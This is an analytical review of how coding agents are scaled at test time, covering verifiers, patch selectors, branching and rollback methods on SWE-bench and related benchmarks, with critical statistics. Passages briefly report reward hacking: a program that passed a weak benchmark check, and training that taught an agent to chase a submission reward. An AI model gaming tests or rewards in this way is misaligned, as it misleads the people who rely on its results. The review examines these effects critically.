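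Raghavendra and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified from two open models and gave the same attempts to several selectors. Self-consistency, a form of voting, picks the patch whose text is most similar to the others. The patch classifier is GPT-5, which reads the issue and the patch. For the next two selectors, Sonnet 4.5 explores the codebase. It writes a set of tests for one and its own patch for the other, and GPT-5 compares the candidates to that patch. The shares recovered are calculated from the printed scores.

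| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Share recovered | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (best@1) | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Model-written tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Sonnet's patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubrics | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
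| Perfect choice (pass@16) | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

Every selector did much better than a random choice. Rubrics beat the patch classifier with both models, by 3.5 and 4.0 points, but each lead is less than twice the standard error. The two results are also not independent, because they use the same tasks and verifier.

Model-written tests did worse here than a model that only read the patch, whereas CodeMonkeys found the opposite. One likely reason is that CodeMonkeys had ten test scripts per task, each from a separate attempt, while here Sonnet wrote a single test file, and every patch scored zero if that file was missing. The model that read the patches was also better here, GPT-5 rather than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in CodeMonkeys.

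These results don't show that a rubric is a good way to spend money on a single issue. Sonnet 4.5 is far better at programming than either Qwen model and was the best model Deng and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Pro. A user who pays for it to study the codebase could ask it for a patch instead of a rubric. The case for rubrics would be stronger if a cheap model could write them, and Raghavendra and colleagues report some success in training smaller open models to do so.

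Rubrics may also catch faults that the benchmark misses. When a patch passed the hidden tests but scored low on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the criticisms useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% came from faults in the rubric, such as requiring one particular fix. Best@k counts both against the verifier.

### Why more candidates can stop helping

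Coverage can only rise as k grows, but the score after selection may level off or fall. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case of levelling off on MATH, a set of mathematics problems without automatic checks. When they increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best score from voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

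This is partly because the tasks that a larger k newly covers are those on which almost every attempt is wrong. When only one attempt in a hundred is correct, a majority vote can't pick it, and a scorer must rank it above the other 99.

The rubric scores show roughly how hard that is. A random correct patch from the Qwen3-32B attempts has a higher rubric score than a random wrong one about 89% of the time. If the scores of correct and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, one correct patch would outscore all four of four wrong ones 71% of the time, and all 15 of 15 wrong ones only 49% of the time.

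More candidates also bring more convincing mistakes, and these can make the final score fall. Suppose that an attempt at some task has a 60% chance of being correct, a 35% chance of being plainly wrong and a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that the verifier scores above any correct patch. The verifier then succeeds if no convincing mistake turns up and at least one attempt is correct:

best@k = 0.95^k − 0.35^k.

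Suppose each independent attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, a 35% chance of being wrong and scored below any correct attempt, and a 5% chance of being wrong and scored above every correct attempt. If the verifier picks the attempt with the highest score, the chance that its pick is correct rises from 60% with one attempt to 81% with three, then falls to 66% with eight and 44% with 16. Over the same range, pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, rises from 60% to nearly 100%. A better verifier lowers the 5%, so the decline starts at a larger number of attempts.

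The two older scorers in the *SWE-World* comparison showed a somewhat similar pattern. The *R2E-Gym* scorer stopped improving at about five candidates, and the OpenHands scorer's results fluctuated from three onwards.

### Evidence instead of a score

A verifier's scores also need to be far enough apart for their order to be meaningful. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined LLM-as-a-Verifier, an earlier method in which a language model compares attempts in pairs to score each one. The study used five recorded attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts were correct on 50 tasks and none were correct on three, so the verifier's choice could affect the result only on the other 36.

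Of the 180 attempts at those 36 tasks, 139 scored between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the top two scores for a task was 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was less than 0.02. With gaps this small, a slight change in wording or in the order of comparison might change which attempt wins, although close scores are not wrong in themselves, since selection depends only on their ranking.

Their own system replaces the score with a set of checks:

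1. One model lists the claims that an attempt makes about its result.
2. Another writes the requirements for the task without seeing the attempt, so the agent can't lower the standard it has to meet.
3. Other models design checks for the claims and requirements, run them in the environment that the agent left behind and review the evidence.
4. A fixed program converts the evidence into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted", and ranks the attempts.

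With GPT-5.6-luna as the verifier's model, the system picked a correct attempt on 80 of the 89 tasks, compared with 74 for LLM-as-a-Verifier using the same model. LLM-as-a-Verifier had reported about 78 with another model, and a perfect verifier would have reached 86. On the 36 tasks where the choice mattered, the system picked correctly on 30, while LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24 with GPT-5.6-luna and about 28 with the other model.

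The scoring rule probably favours the new system, because it counts a task as a success if any attempt tied for first place is correct. Ties are more likely with five possible verdicts than with a continuous score, and a verifier that gave every attempt the same verdict would get the maximum score of 86. A user would have to break ties and would sometimes pick an incorrect attempt, so 80 is an upper limit.

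Checks can also fail in ways that more careful scoring would not fix. In two of the six remaining misses, the system verified a wrong attempt because it relied on files that the agent had changed. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

The same system can check claims while an agent is still working and make the agent continue if it tries to stop too early. This raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks a plain agent solved from 63 to 73 of 87, but took about ten times as long. Sun, Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a plain agent given the same extra time.

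In one case, the system rejected an attempt that had passed the benchmark. The task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a 2×2 matrix on which the program's eigenvector failed the check stated in the task. The benchmark had tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but two of the matrix's entries were around 10²³, so the fault looks more like an ordinary rounding error. Under the benchmark's rules, rejecting this program counts as a mistake.

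## Branching from earlier attempts: SWE-Replay

Independent attempts at the same issue repeat a lot of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Trail*, ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 300 issues. On average, one attempt solved 58.4 issues, a second added 13.1, a third 8.0, a fourth 5.1 and a fifth 3.4. On issues where every attempt failed, the agent tended to edit the same files each time. For a typical pair of failed attempts, the files that both edited made up 84% of the files that either edited. On 93 of 198 such issues, all the attempts edited exactly the same files.

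*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reduces this repetition by starting some attempts partway through earlier ones. The first attempt runs from the beginning and is saved in an archive. Before each later attempt, the scaffold randomly chooses, with equal odds, whether to start afresh or branch from an archived attempt. To branch, it picks a step from the archive, restores the code and conversation to their state just before that step, and has the agent write the step again and continue to a new patch. The scaffold then adds the new attempt, including the steps it reused, to the archive so that later attempts can branch from it.

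The procedure resembles Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning method described in *First return, then explore* (2020). Go-Explore also keeps an archive of states, returns to one, explores from there and stores the new states it finds. SWE-Replay has no value agent, so unlike SWE-Search, it works with agents that write their own shell commands.

### Choosing where to branch

The scaffold narrows the archive in three stages. It first drops every attempt whose final patch breaks one of the project's existing tests. Ding and Zhang reason that these attempts often contain misleading steps, such as a detour into irrelevant files, which a branch would inherit.

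It then groups the remaining steps by the set of files that the agent had opened before each one. Two steps from different attempts fall into the same group if the agent had seen the same files. The chance of choosing group i, which contains v_i steps, is

p_i = e^(1/v_i) / (the sum of e^(1/v) over all groups),

so groups with few steps have better odds.

Suppose the archive holds a single attempt of 30 steps. During the first 12, the agent opens a new file at every second step, which creates six groups of two steps each. It then edits and tests for 18 steps without opening another file, and these form a seventh group. A random choice among the 30 steps would land in the last 18 steps 60% of the time, while the formula selects one of them about 10% of the time. Most of this drop comes from the grouping, since giving the seven groups equal odds would already reduce the share to 14%. The rule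 therefore shifts branching towards the part of an attempt where the agent is still deciding which files matter.

Within the chosen group, the scaffold favours steps where the model wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the assumption that these are the difficult decisions. Ding and Zhang count paragraphs rather than words because a long passage may be mostly copied code. In their example, step 19 has more text than step 18 but contains two drafts of an edit, while step 18 has several short paragraphs about the program's logic.

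In this last stage, a step's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(number of paragraphs), so a step with six paragraphs is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with three. The preference for rare file sets is much weaker, since the rarest possible set is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the most common one.

### Restoring the code

SWE-Replay usually restores a step from saved code changes. After each step, the scaffold records how the repository differs from its original state. To return to step 15, it applies the changes recorded after step 14 to a clean copy of the repository, which takes a few seconds.

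This fails if the agent has changed something outside the repository, for example by installing a package. The scaffold therefore searches the agent's commands for patterns that suggest such a change. If it finds one, it reruns all the earlier commands instead, which is slower.

The pattern search has to be reliable, because agents often leave files outside the repository. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the two scaffolds that Ding and Zhang use. It starts with only a command line and encourages the agent to write its own tools as it works. One published example of such a tool, a program that displays library catalogue records, is in the temporary folder `/tmp`, so saved changes to the repository would not restore it. *SPROUT* avoids this problem by restoring the whole file system.

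### Ten attempts against ten attempts

Ding and Zhang compared SWE-Replay with ordinary repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Verified, they gave both methods ten attempts per task and the same selector. The selector uses the existing tests and majority vote from *Agentless* but not its model-written tests. This comparison is fairer than the main one for SWE-Search.

| Scaffold and model | Ten fresh attempts | SWE-Replay | Extra tasks (of 500) | Cost per task |
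|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 60.2% | 11 | $1.52 to $1.32 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral-Small-2 | 62.2% | 63.2% | 5 | $1.53 to $1.36 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 75.6% | 1 | $2.88 to $2.38 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Devstral-Small-2 | 63.2% | 65.0% | 9 | $1.54 to $1.36 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.6% | 75.8% | 1 | $2.93 to $2.59 |

SWE-Replay resolved more tasks in every row, by 1.1 points on average, and cost 11% to 17% less. The abstract reports savings of "up to 17.4%" and improvements of "up to 3.8%". The 3.8% is a relative improvement, equal to 2.2 points on a starting score of 58.0. The largest saving came from Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, which resolved only one more task, and the largest improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saved 13%.

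None of these gains is large enough by itself to rule out chance. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 60% on Verified is about 2.2 points, which equals the largest gain in the table. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. That estimate is for single attempts, and a vote over ten attempts should vary less, but the table gives only one score per setting.

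Ding and Zhang also tested Devstral-Small-2 in mini-SWE-agent on two other benchmarks. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with five attempts per task, the score rose from 28.73% to 28.97% and the cost fell by 3%. The first score corresponds to 210 tasks. The second doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, but the gain is at most about two tasks.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose much more, from 31.0% to 38.0% (93 to 114 of 300 tasks), while the cost fell by 9%. This gain is about two and a half times its standard error and is the best evidence that SWE-Replay finds better patches. However, it is also the largest of seven comparisons, and the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. Nothing in the method is specific to languages other than Python, so it is unclear why the same model and scaffold gained seven times as many points on Multilingual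 as on Verified.

### What the ten attempts bought

The baseline in these comparisons is ten attempts and a vote, which does not always improve much on a single attempt. Xia and colleagues report that one attempt with Gemini 3 Pro resolved 74.2% of Verified in mini-SWE-agent, at 46 cents per task. Ten fresh attempts in the same scaffold scored 75.4%, and SWE-Replay scored 75.6% at $2.38. In Live-SWE-agent, one attempt scored 77.4% at 48 cents, higher than either ten-attempt method scored in mini-SWE-agent.

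The single attempts came from separate experiments, possibly with different settings, and a gap of 1.6 points could be noise. But the results show no clear benefit from the other nine attempts in Live-SWE-agent. Letting the agent write its own tools added more to a single attempt (3.2 points for 2 cents) than SWE-Replay added to ten attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had more room to improve. Vals AI, which runs its own benchmark tests, lists it at 54.4% in mini-SWE-agent. If that figure is a fair baseline, voting among ten fresh attempts added 3.6 points and branching added another 2.2. Ding and Zhang ran this model at a temperature of 0.8 and the other two at 0.2, so its attempts probably varied more. At a low temperature, an agent that returns to an earlier step may write the same step again.

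### Where the savings come from

The first of the ten attempts is always fresh, and each of the others has an even chance of being a branch, so 4.5 are branches on average. Branching could therefore save at most about 45%, even if branches required no computation. On Verified, the models wrote 12.5% to 19.7% less text. If a branch, including the part it reuses, is as long as a fresh attempt, each branch skipped 28% to 44% of a full attempt's text on average.

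In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar saving directly. They took failed attempts, returned to a point shortly before the agent's first edit to the source code, and let the agent continue with a new plan. This used 33% to 41% fewer tokens than restarting. Among 500 attempts by Qwen3-coder on Verified, the first source-code edit came after a median of 60% of the actions, which leaves a lot of investigation to reuse.

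Skipping early steps saves relatively little reading, because the agent rereads its history at every step and that history is still short at the start. In four of the five settings on Verified, SWE-Replay cut the text the models read by a smaller percentage than the text they wrote.

The dollar figures assume that the user explicitly stores earlier text in the provider's cache, which makes rereading it cheaper. Ding and Zhang chose this because automatic caching doesn't guarantee a discount. The figures leave out waiting time. Ten fresh attempts can run at once, but a branch has to wait for an earlier attempt to finish.

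### Which parts of the method matter

Ding and Zhang tested each part by running Devstral-Small-2 in Live-SWE-agent on a 50-task subset of Verified, with half the tasks from the web framework Django and half from the documentation tool Sphinx.

| Method | Resolve rate | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh attempts | 52% | 26 | $1.73 |
| Branching at random steps | 56% | 28 | $1.78 |
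| Also dropping attempts that break tests | 56% | 28 | $1.53 |
| Also favouring rare file sets | 58% | 29 | $1.55 |
| Also favouring steps with more reasoning | 60% | 30 | $1.52 |

If the results are taken at face value, half the gain comes from branching itself, and each of the two rules for choosing a step adds one solved task. Dropping bad attempts adds no solved tasks but accounts for the whole saving, since branching without it costs slightly more than starting afresh. Attempts that break existing tests may lead to long, unproductive continuations.

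Differences of one task are too small to rank the method's parts. The full method gains 8 points on these 50 tasks, but only 1.8 on all 500 with the same model and scaffold. The subset overstates the benefit more than fourfold, either by chance or because the method suits those two projects.

The same caution applies to several smaller tests on the subset. Grouping steps by the functions the agent had read scored 60%, the same as grouping by files, while grouping by the raw output of its commands scored 58%. Measuring reasoning by length instead of number of paragraphs also scored 58%. Making the odds proportional to the preference for each step, without the exponential, lowered the score to 56%. Ding and Zhang explain that the exponential spreads the choices more evenly. That is true for the rule based on file sets, but the exponential makes the choices less even for the rule based on paragraph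 counts.

SWE-Replay also tested a language-model judge in place of the rules. Devstral-Small-2 rated every step in the archive from 0 to 1, and the scaffold favoured steps with higher ratings. This version resolved 27 tasks (54%), compared with 28 (56%) for random choice and 30 (60%) for the full method. It cost $3.31 per task instead of $1.52, because the ratings cost $1.87.

The model's ratings had little effect on which steps were chosen, so this result is weaker evidence against relying on a model's judgement than Ding and Zhang suggest. A step's chance of being chosen was proportional to e^(rating), so a perfect step rated 1 was only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a useless one rated 0, and a step rated 0.9 was only 1.35 times as likely as one rated 0.6. With many steps in the archive, this is close to choosing at random, and it performed about as well as random choice. SWE-Search,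 by comparison, always moves to the node with the highest score. A stronger judge, or a formula that gave more weight to differences in rating, might have done better, although rating every step would still take extra computation.

Li and colleagues test indirectly whether the branching point matters. Their system uses five earlier attempts at an issue to choose where a new attempt should branch, then briefly tries two continuations from that point and keeps the better one. They trained another model on the resulting attempts and tested it on SWE-bench Pro. The model resolved 42.8% of the tasks when earlier attempts had guided the branching in its training data, 41.5% when the branching points were random and 41.2% when the training attempts were independent. Each figure is an average over three training runs, but the 1.3-point advantage over random branching is smaller than one standard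 error by Wang's rule.

### More correct patches or more tasks covered

Ding and Zhang give a theoretical argument for why branching should beat fresh attempts. They consider a hard task that a fresh attempt solves with a small probability p. They assume that all attempts have the same number of steps and that only one path leads to the solution. They also assume that a branch from any step of a correct attempt always succeeds. The probability that attempt number t succeeds is then

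P(t) = ½p + ½ × [(1 − (1−p)^(t−1)) × S + (1−p)^(t−1) × S′].

The first term covers fresh starts. In the brackets, 1 − (1−p)^(t−1) stands for the probability that the archive already contains a correct attempt, and S is the probability that the scaffold then picks a step from it. S′ is the probability that a branch finds the solution when every archived attempt is wrong. Ding and Zhang treat S′ as negligible on hard tasks and drop it. P(t) is then at least p if

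S ≥ p / (1 − (1−p)^(t−1)) ≈ 1/(t−1).

If one of the t−1 archived attempts is correct, a random choice picks a step from it with probability 1/(t−1). Any rule that does better than random therefore makes attempt t more likely to succeed than an attempt started from scratch.

The algebra is correct, but it counts every success, while coverage counts only the first success on each task. When S′ is zero, a branch can't succeed until a fresh attempt has, so each attempt after the first has only half the usual chance of finding the first solution. If p = 5%, the chance that ten attempts include a correct one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, when all ten are fresh, and 1 − 0.95 × 0.975⁹, or 24%, with SWE-Replay.

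Under these assumptions, SWE-Replay with random branching and fresh attempts both produce an average of 0.5 correct patches per task. SWE-Replay's correct patches are concentrated on fewer tasks, with about two on each task it solves, compared with 1.2 for fresh attempts. A better rule for choosing which steps to branch from would produce more correct patches on the same tasks. This can still raise the final score because the selector takes a majority vote. One correct patch among ten can easily lose to a wrong patch that appears twice, while three correct copies would beat it.

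Wrong patches can multiply in the same way, an effect the theory leaves out. An agent that resumes near the end of a wrong attempt will probably finish with much the same patch, which then gets another vote. The scaffold removes a wrong attempt from the archive only if it breaks an existing test, and many wrong patches don't.

Ding and Zhang's evidence from real attempts suggests a different benefit, which is that branching helps the agent explore more of the project. They ranked the files in each project by how often the agent opened them. SWE-Replay and fresh attempts opened the top-ranked files about equally often, but SWE-Replay opened the low-ranked ones more often. In one example, the issue names `message.py` as the likely location of the bug. The fresh attempts concentrated on that file and failed, while a branch went on to `utils.py` and fixed the underlying fault.

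If no earlier attempt had solved that issue, the branch is a case of S′, which the theory drops. But S′ may not be negligible in general. When Patel and colleagues resumed failed attempts with a repair plan from a separate model call, the agent solved 79 of 223 tasks. The plan probably accounts for much of that success, and a fresh attempt would have solved some of those tasks anyway, but some of the failed attempts could clearly still lead to a solution.

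Opening more files does not necessarily solve more tasks, however, since many files are rarely opened because they are irrelevant. Pass@10 would show whether the wider exploration raises coverage or whether SWE-Replay mainly helps the vote choose a correct patch. Ding and Zhang report only the scores of the submitted patches. They had ten finished patches for every task on Verified, so they could have calculated pass@10 for both methods by running the hidden tests on the remaining patches, with no further model calls.

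## Agents that decide for themselves when to go back

SWE-Search and SWE-Replay both use formulas to choose where to branch, but several systems from 2026 leave that choice to the language model that does the programming. The choice can then take into account what happened on each branch, rather than only numbers. In the main test on SWE-bench Verified, such an agent scored 11.6 points higher than the agent it was compared with, but giving the other agent a better prompt, without any training, would have halved that lead.

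### One model in two roles

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, describe a system from Meta in which one language model alternates between two roles, Reflection and Execution:

1. In the Reflection role, the model reads the issue and a short summary, called a card, of every saved state. It picks one state and writes an instruction for what to do from there.
2. The scaffold restores the code and the conversation that led to that state.
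3. In the Execution role, the model carries out the instruction with the usual tools, seeing nothing from other branches. It then saves a new state with its own card or proposes a finished patch.
4. Back in the Reflection role, the model accepts the patch, which ends the search, or picks another state.

On the `kernS` task, for example, one card might record that the agent has reproduced the crash and found the function, and a later card might record that its edit broke three existing tests. The model could then return to the first state with the instruction to assign `kern` earlier in the function. The failed edit would disappear from the code and the conversation, but the card describing it would remain visible in the Reflection role.

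Li and colleagues object to scoring each state, as UCT does, because a state's usefulness can change when the agent finds new evidence in another branch, and because a score does not tell the agent what to do after it returns to a state. The second objection applies less to SWE-Search, which also gives the agent a written critique. UCT has the advantage that its bonus for rarely visited branches keeps growing until the search tries them again, whereas nothing forces the model in TreeFlex to reconsider a branch it wrongly dismissed. No experiment in *TreeFlex* compares the two ways of choosing where to return on the same saved states.

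The search runs one step at a time. On software tasks, the model can pick a state at most ten times, and each state can have at most two continuations. Restoring a state starts a new shell, so running processes are lost.

### TreeFlex and FoldAgent on SWE-bench Verified

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) introduced the comparison system, FoldAgent, which also divides its work into branches, but does so to save context. The main agent hands a subtask to a temporary branch, and when the branch finishes, a short report replaces its full history. All branches edit the same copy of the code, so FoldAgent cannot return to an earlier version.

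Li and colleagues ran both systems three times on each of the 500 tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They also wrote a new prompt for FoldAgent with instructions to split a repair into small steps and give each one to a branch. They then trained all three versions with reinforcement learning and tested them again.

| System | Training | Resolve rate | Pass@3 | Turns per run | Minutes per run |
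|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | none | 31.7% | 44.0% | 34 | 5.0 |
| FoldAgent, step-by-step prompt | none | 49.5% | 63.0% | 132 | 21.9 |
| TreeFlex | none | 51.1% | 64.4% | 98 | 24.8 |
| FoldAgent | yes | 43.3% | 57.8% | 49 | 6.4 |
| FoldAgent, step-by-step prompt | yes | 45.2% | 58.2% | 96 | 10.0 |
| TreeFlex | yes | 54.9% | 68.0% | 113 | 29.3 |

Before training, TreeFlex led the original FoldAgent by 19.4 points. The new prompt closed 17.8 points of that gap. The remaining 1.6 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−0.7 to 4.0) includes zero.

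The original prompt did badly because the model was meant to use branching but launched a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs, and 96% of runs ended when they filled the context. The 31.7% score is therefore close to that of a plain loop that runs out of context.

After training, TreeFlex led the original FoldAgent by 11.6 points and the version with the new prompt by 9.7. But training had made the new-prompt version worse. During training it earned a reward only if it formally submitted its patch, while the final test graded whatever code it left behind. It learned to submit more often, and the share of runs that both submitted and succeeded rose from 31.5% to 40.8%, but the share that succeeded without submitting fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. The best version of FoldAgent is therefore the untrained one with the new prompt, which trained TreeFlex beats by 5.4 points.

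The advantage looks larger if only submitted patches count. Trained TreeFlex scores 53.6% on that measure, compared with 40.8% for the best FoldAgent. Part of this gap comes from a rule in the TreeFlex scaffold that makes submitting the only action allowed in the model's last three turns, which FoldAgent lacks.

TreeFlex is also slow. After training, a run took 4.6 times as long as one with the original FoldAgent and nearly three times as long as one with the new prompt.

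### Memory and search are mixed

In the software test, both systems had a limit of 32,768 tokens beyond the initial prompt, which a repository task can easily exceed. When TreeFlex fills its context, it can continue because the scaffold replaces the old conversation with the cards and a shortened list of code changes. The other system stops. TreeFlex's lead may therefore come from better use of memory, from returning to earlier states, or from both. The test did not include a plain loop with a normal amount of context, which might have matched TreeFlex if it had room for the whole conversation.

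FoldAgent's original results show how much an agent can gain from managing its memory without returning to earlier code. With a larger model and the same 32,000-token limit, it resolved 58.0% of Verified after training, which raised its score by 8.8 points. According to *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, it beat agents with ten times as much context.

Li and colleagues did run plain loops on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require searching through documents. All the agents used the same 4B model, trained separately for each method. The plain loop answered 41.5% correctly with the 32,000-token limit and 42.7% with a limit of 254,000, while TreeFlex answered 48.8% with the smaller limit, so extra memory alone doesn't explain its advantage on these questions. Five plain runs with a majority vote used about as many searches and document reads as one TreeFlex run,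 but reached only 44.0%.

That finding may not apply to software. The typical plain run on BrowseComp-Plus peaked at about 25,500 tokens, so the limit rarely mattered. But on SWE-bench Verified, the limit ended nearly every run of the original FoldAgent.

### Fewer returns after training

To train TreeFlex, Li and colleagues let the model search eight times on each task and compared each result with the average of the eight. If two searches succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the choices in the successful searches more likely, including the choice of which state to resume. The model gets no separate reward for going back or for any particular shape of tree.

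After this training, the model returned to an earlier state in 12.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, down from 43.0%, while its resolve rate rose from 51.1% to 54.9%. A second training run, which gave longer searches more weight, resulted in returns in 24.7% of runs and a resolve rate of 52.1%.

The best version of TreeFlex therefore worked along a single line in 88% of its runs. It still had short segments with one instruction each and a review before every submission, but neither needs a tree. The model may have learned to avoid mistakes it previously had to undo. It may also have learned that many of its returns wasted turns. A version of TreeFlex that could never go back would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

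Such training does not always cause this decline. On BrowseComp-Plus, it slightly raised the share of searches with more than one branch, from 53% to 59%. Other ways of weighting the training data raised the share to 66% or 83%, but the final scores differed by only about two points. Li and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

### A rollback tool and a lesson

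*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary agent loop a tool for going back. The agent calls the tool when it judges that its current approach has failed, and it must give a reason. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to grant the request.

The reviewer also checks the agent's progress on a schedule. After each check it gives an urgency u between 0 and 1, and the next check follows after

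L = 4 + 4 × (1 − u) steps.

The next check comes after five steps if the urgency is 0.75 and after eight if it is 0. If the reviewer decides to go back, further model calls narrow down where the mistake began and search for the latest saved state without it, since going back further would discard useful work.

The scaffold then restores the environment and the agent's conversation, but keeps a separate memory of the goal, facts about the environment, results from earlier attempts, and the reason for the latest failure. The memory must not describe the agent's current situation, because the rollback has just changed it. It must also record the conditions under which each failure happened. If heating a substance failed because the stove was off, recording only that "heating does not work" would wrongly stop the agent from trying the stove again.

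Yu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that need web searches and files (GAIA). None of these involves fixing a codebase. The gains below are in points over a plain loop with the same model.

| Model | ALFWorld, plain loop | Gain | ScienceWorld, plain loop | Gain | GAIA, plain loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
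| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 14.1 | 31.4% | 5.3 | 19.1% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 8.2 | 67.9% | 8.9 | 34.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.3% | 3.0 | 70.1% | 9.6 | 49.3% | 1.3 |

The agents rarely went back, although they could do so up to 20 times per task. Across models, they averaged 0.9 to 1.3 rollbacks per task on ScienceWorld and 0.2 to 0.5 on GAIA. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B went back about once every 28 tasks. Those rollbacks alone could explain its 3-point gain only if more than 80% of them turned a failure into a success, so some of the gain more likely came from the reviewer's notes or from chance.

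These figures count rollbacks that took place, many of which came from the scheduled checks. In a separate ScienceWorld test without those checks, DeepSeek-V3's requests led to an average of 3.7 reviews per task, and the reviewer granted about a quarter of them. Qwen3-14B's requests led to 5.4 reviews per task, and the reviewer granted about one in eight. The gain over the plain loop in this test was 3 to 5.5 points, compared with 5 to 10 when the scheduled checks were also active. By Wang's rule, a difference on the 271 ScienceWorld tasks has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the agent's own requests plausibly help, but this is not certain.

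Yu and colleagues also measured separately how much going back and keeping lessons each helped. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, keeping lessons without going back added 2.6 points, going back without showing the agent the lessons added 1.5, and doing both added 8.9. With Qwen3.8-27B, the lessons alone added 5.5 points and doing both added 9.6. As in SWE-Search, going back therefore seems most useful when the agent returns with new information.

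Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) bring a similar tool to software in *AgentRewind*. Their agent chooses which saved state to return to and writes a summary of the failed attempt to take back with it. They tested it on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and three other benchmarks. In the ordinary loop, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. With both models, the rewinding agent completed more tasks than agents that continued from their current state or restarted with notes.

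This is the closest test of letting agents decide when to roll back their coding work, but it gives them unusual help. After each submission, the benchmark reports the first requirement the work failed, and the agent can try again. The rollback tool restores only the files in the working folder.

### Search that produces training data

With the kind of training used for TreeFlex, a model learns nothing from the outcomes on a task if all eight attempts fail, because every attempt's score then equals the group's average. The model therefore learns little from the hardest tasks, even though they use a lot of computing. *SPROUT* uses search to find successful attempts at these tasks so that the model can learn from them.

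When an attempt fails, the model reads the attempt and the report from the grading tests, then writes an analysis of what went wrong. It then picks a saved state and writes the first turn of a new continuation, with some reasoning and one or more commands. The scaffold restores the state and runs the commands, and the agent continues without further help. In the main search experiments, each failed task gets up to four branches, then three more if none of those pass.

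The results below are for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. (An unrelated coding agent has the same name.)

| Model | One attempt | Pass@4, fresh attempts | Solved with SPROUT's search | Tokens compared with four fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 52% |
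| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 32% |

A user could not get these scores on an unsolved issue, because the search stops when a patch passes the hidden tests and never has to choose among patches that might be wrong. The same is true of pass@4, but SPROUT's search also uses the failed tests to plan the next branch. *SPROUT* states that these experiments do not measure unassisted performance.

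The information matters far more than returning to an earlier state. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told only that an attempt had failed, and not which tests, it solved 53.1% of the tasks instead of 85.8%. When the scaffold returned to the chosen state but left out the new first turn, the model solved 49.6%. That version ran three branches for each of the 61 tasks that the first attempt had failed, so those tasks got four attempts in all. Four fresh attempts solved 68.1%, so going back without new guidance was much worse than starting again.

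The full search ran 325 branches, so these comparisons somewhat overstate the value of the guidance. But feedback also helped when both searches had the same limit of eight branches per failed task. Planning all eight at once solved 76.1% of the tasks. Planning one at a time and reading the test report after each failure solved 91.2% and used 29% fewer tokens.

### The trained agent without search

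In training, SPROUT replaces the usual eight fresh attempts with two fresh ones and three branches from each. If both fresh attempts fail, the branches begin with a guided first turn. The model then learns from the branches that succeed.

The guidance is a problem for training because it draws on a test report that the trained agent won't have. In an earlier design, the scaffold inserted the guidance as a message from outside, and the agent often quoted test names or expected values from it. SPROUT therefore has the model write the guidance as its own next turn, without mentioning hidden tests or other branches. Training keeps this turn but removes the analysis behind it, so the model learns to take the corrective step using what it can see in an ordinary attempt.

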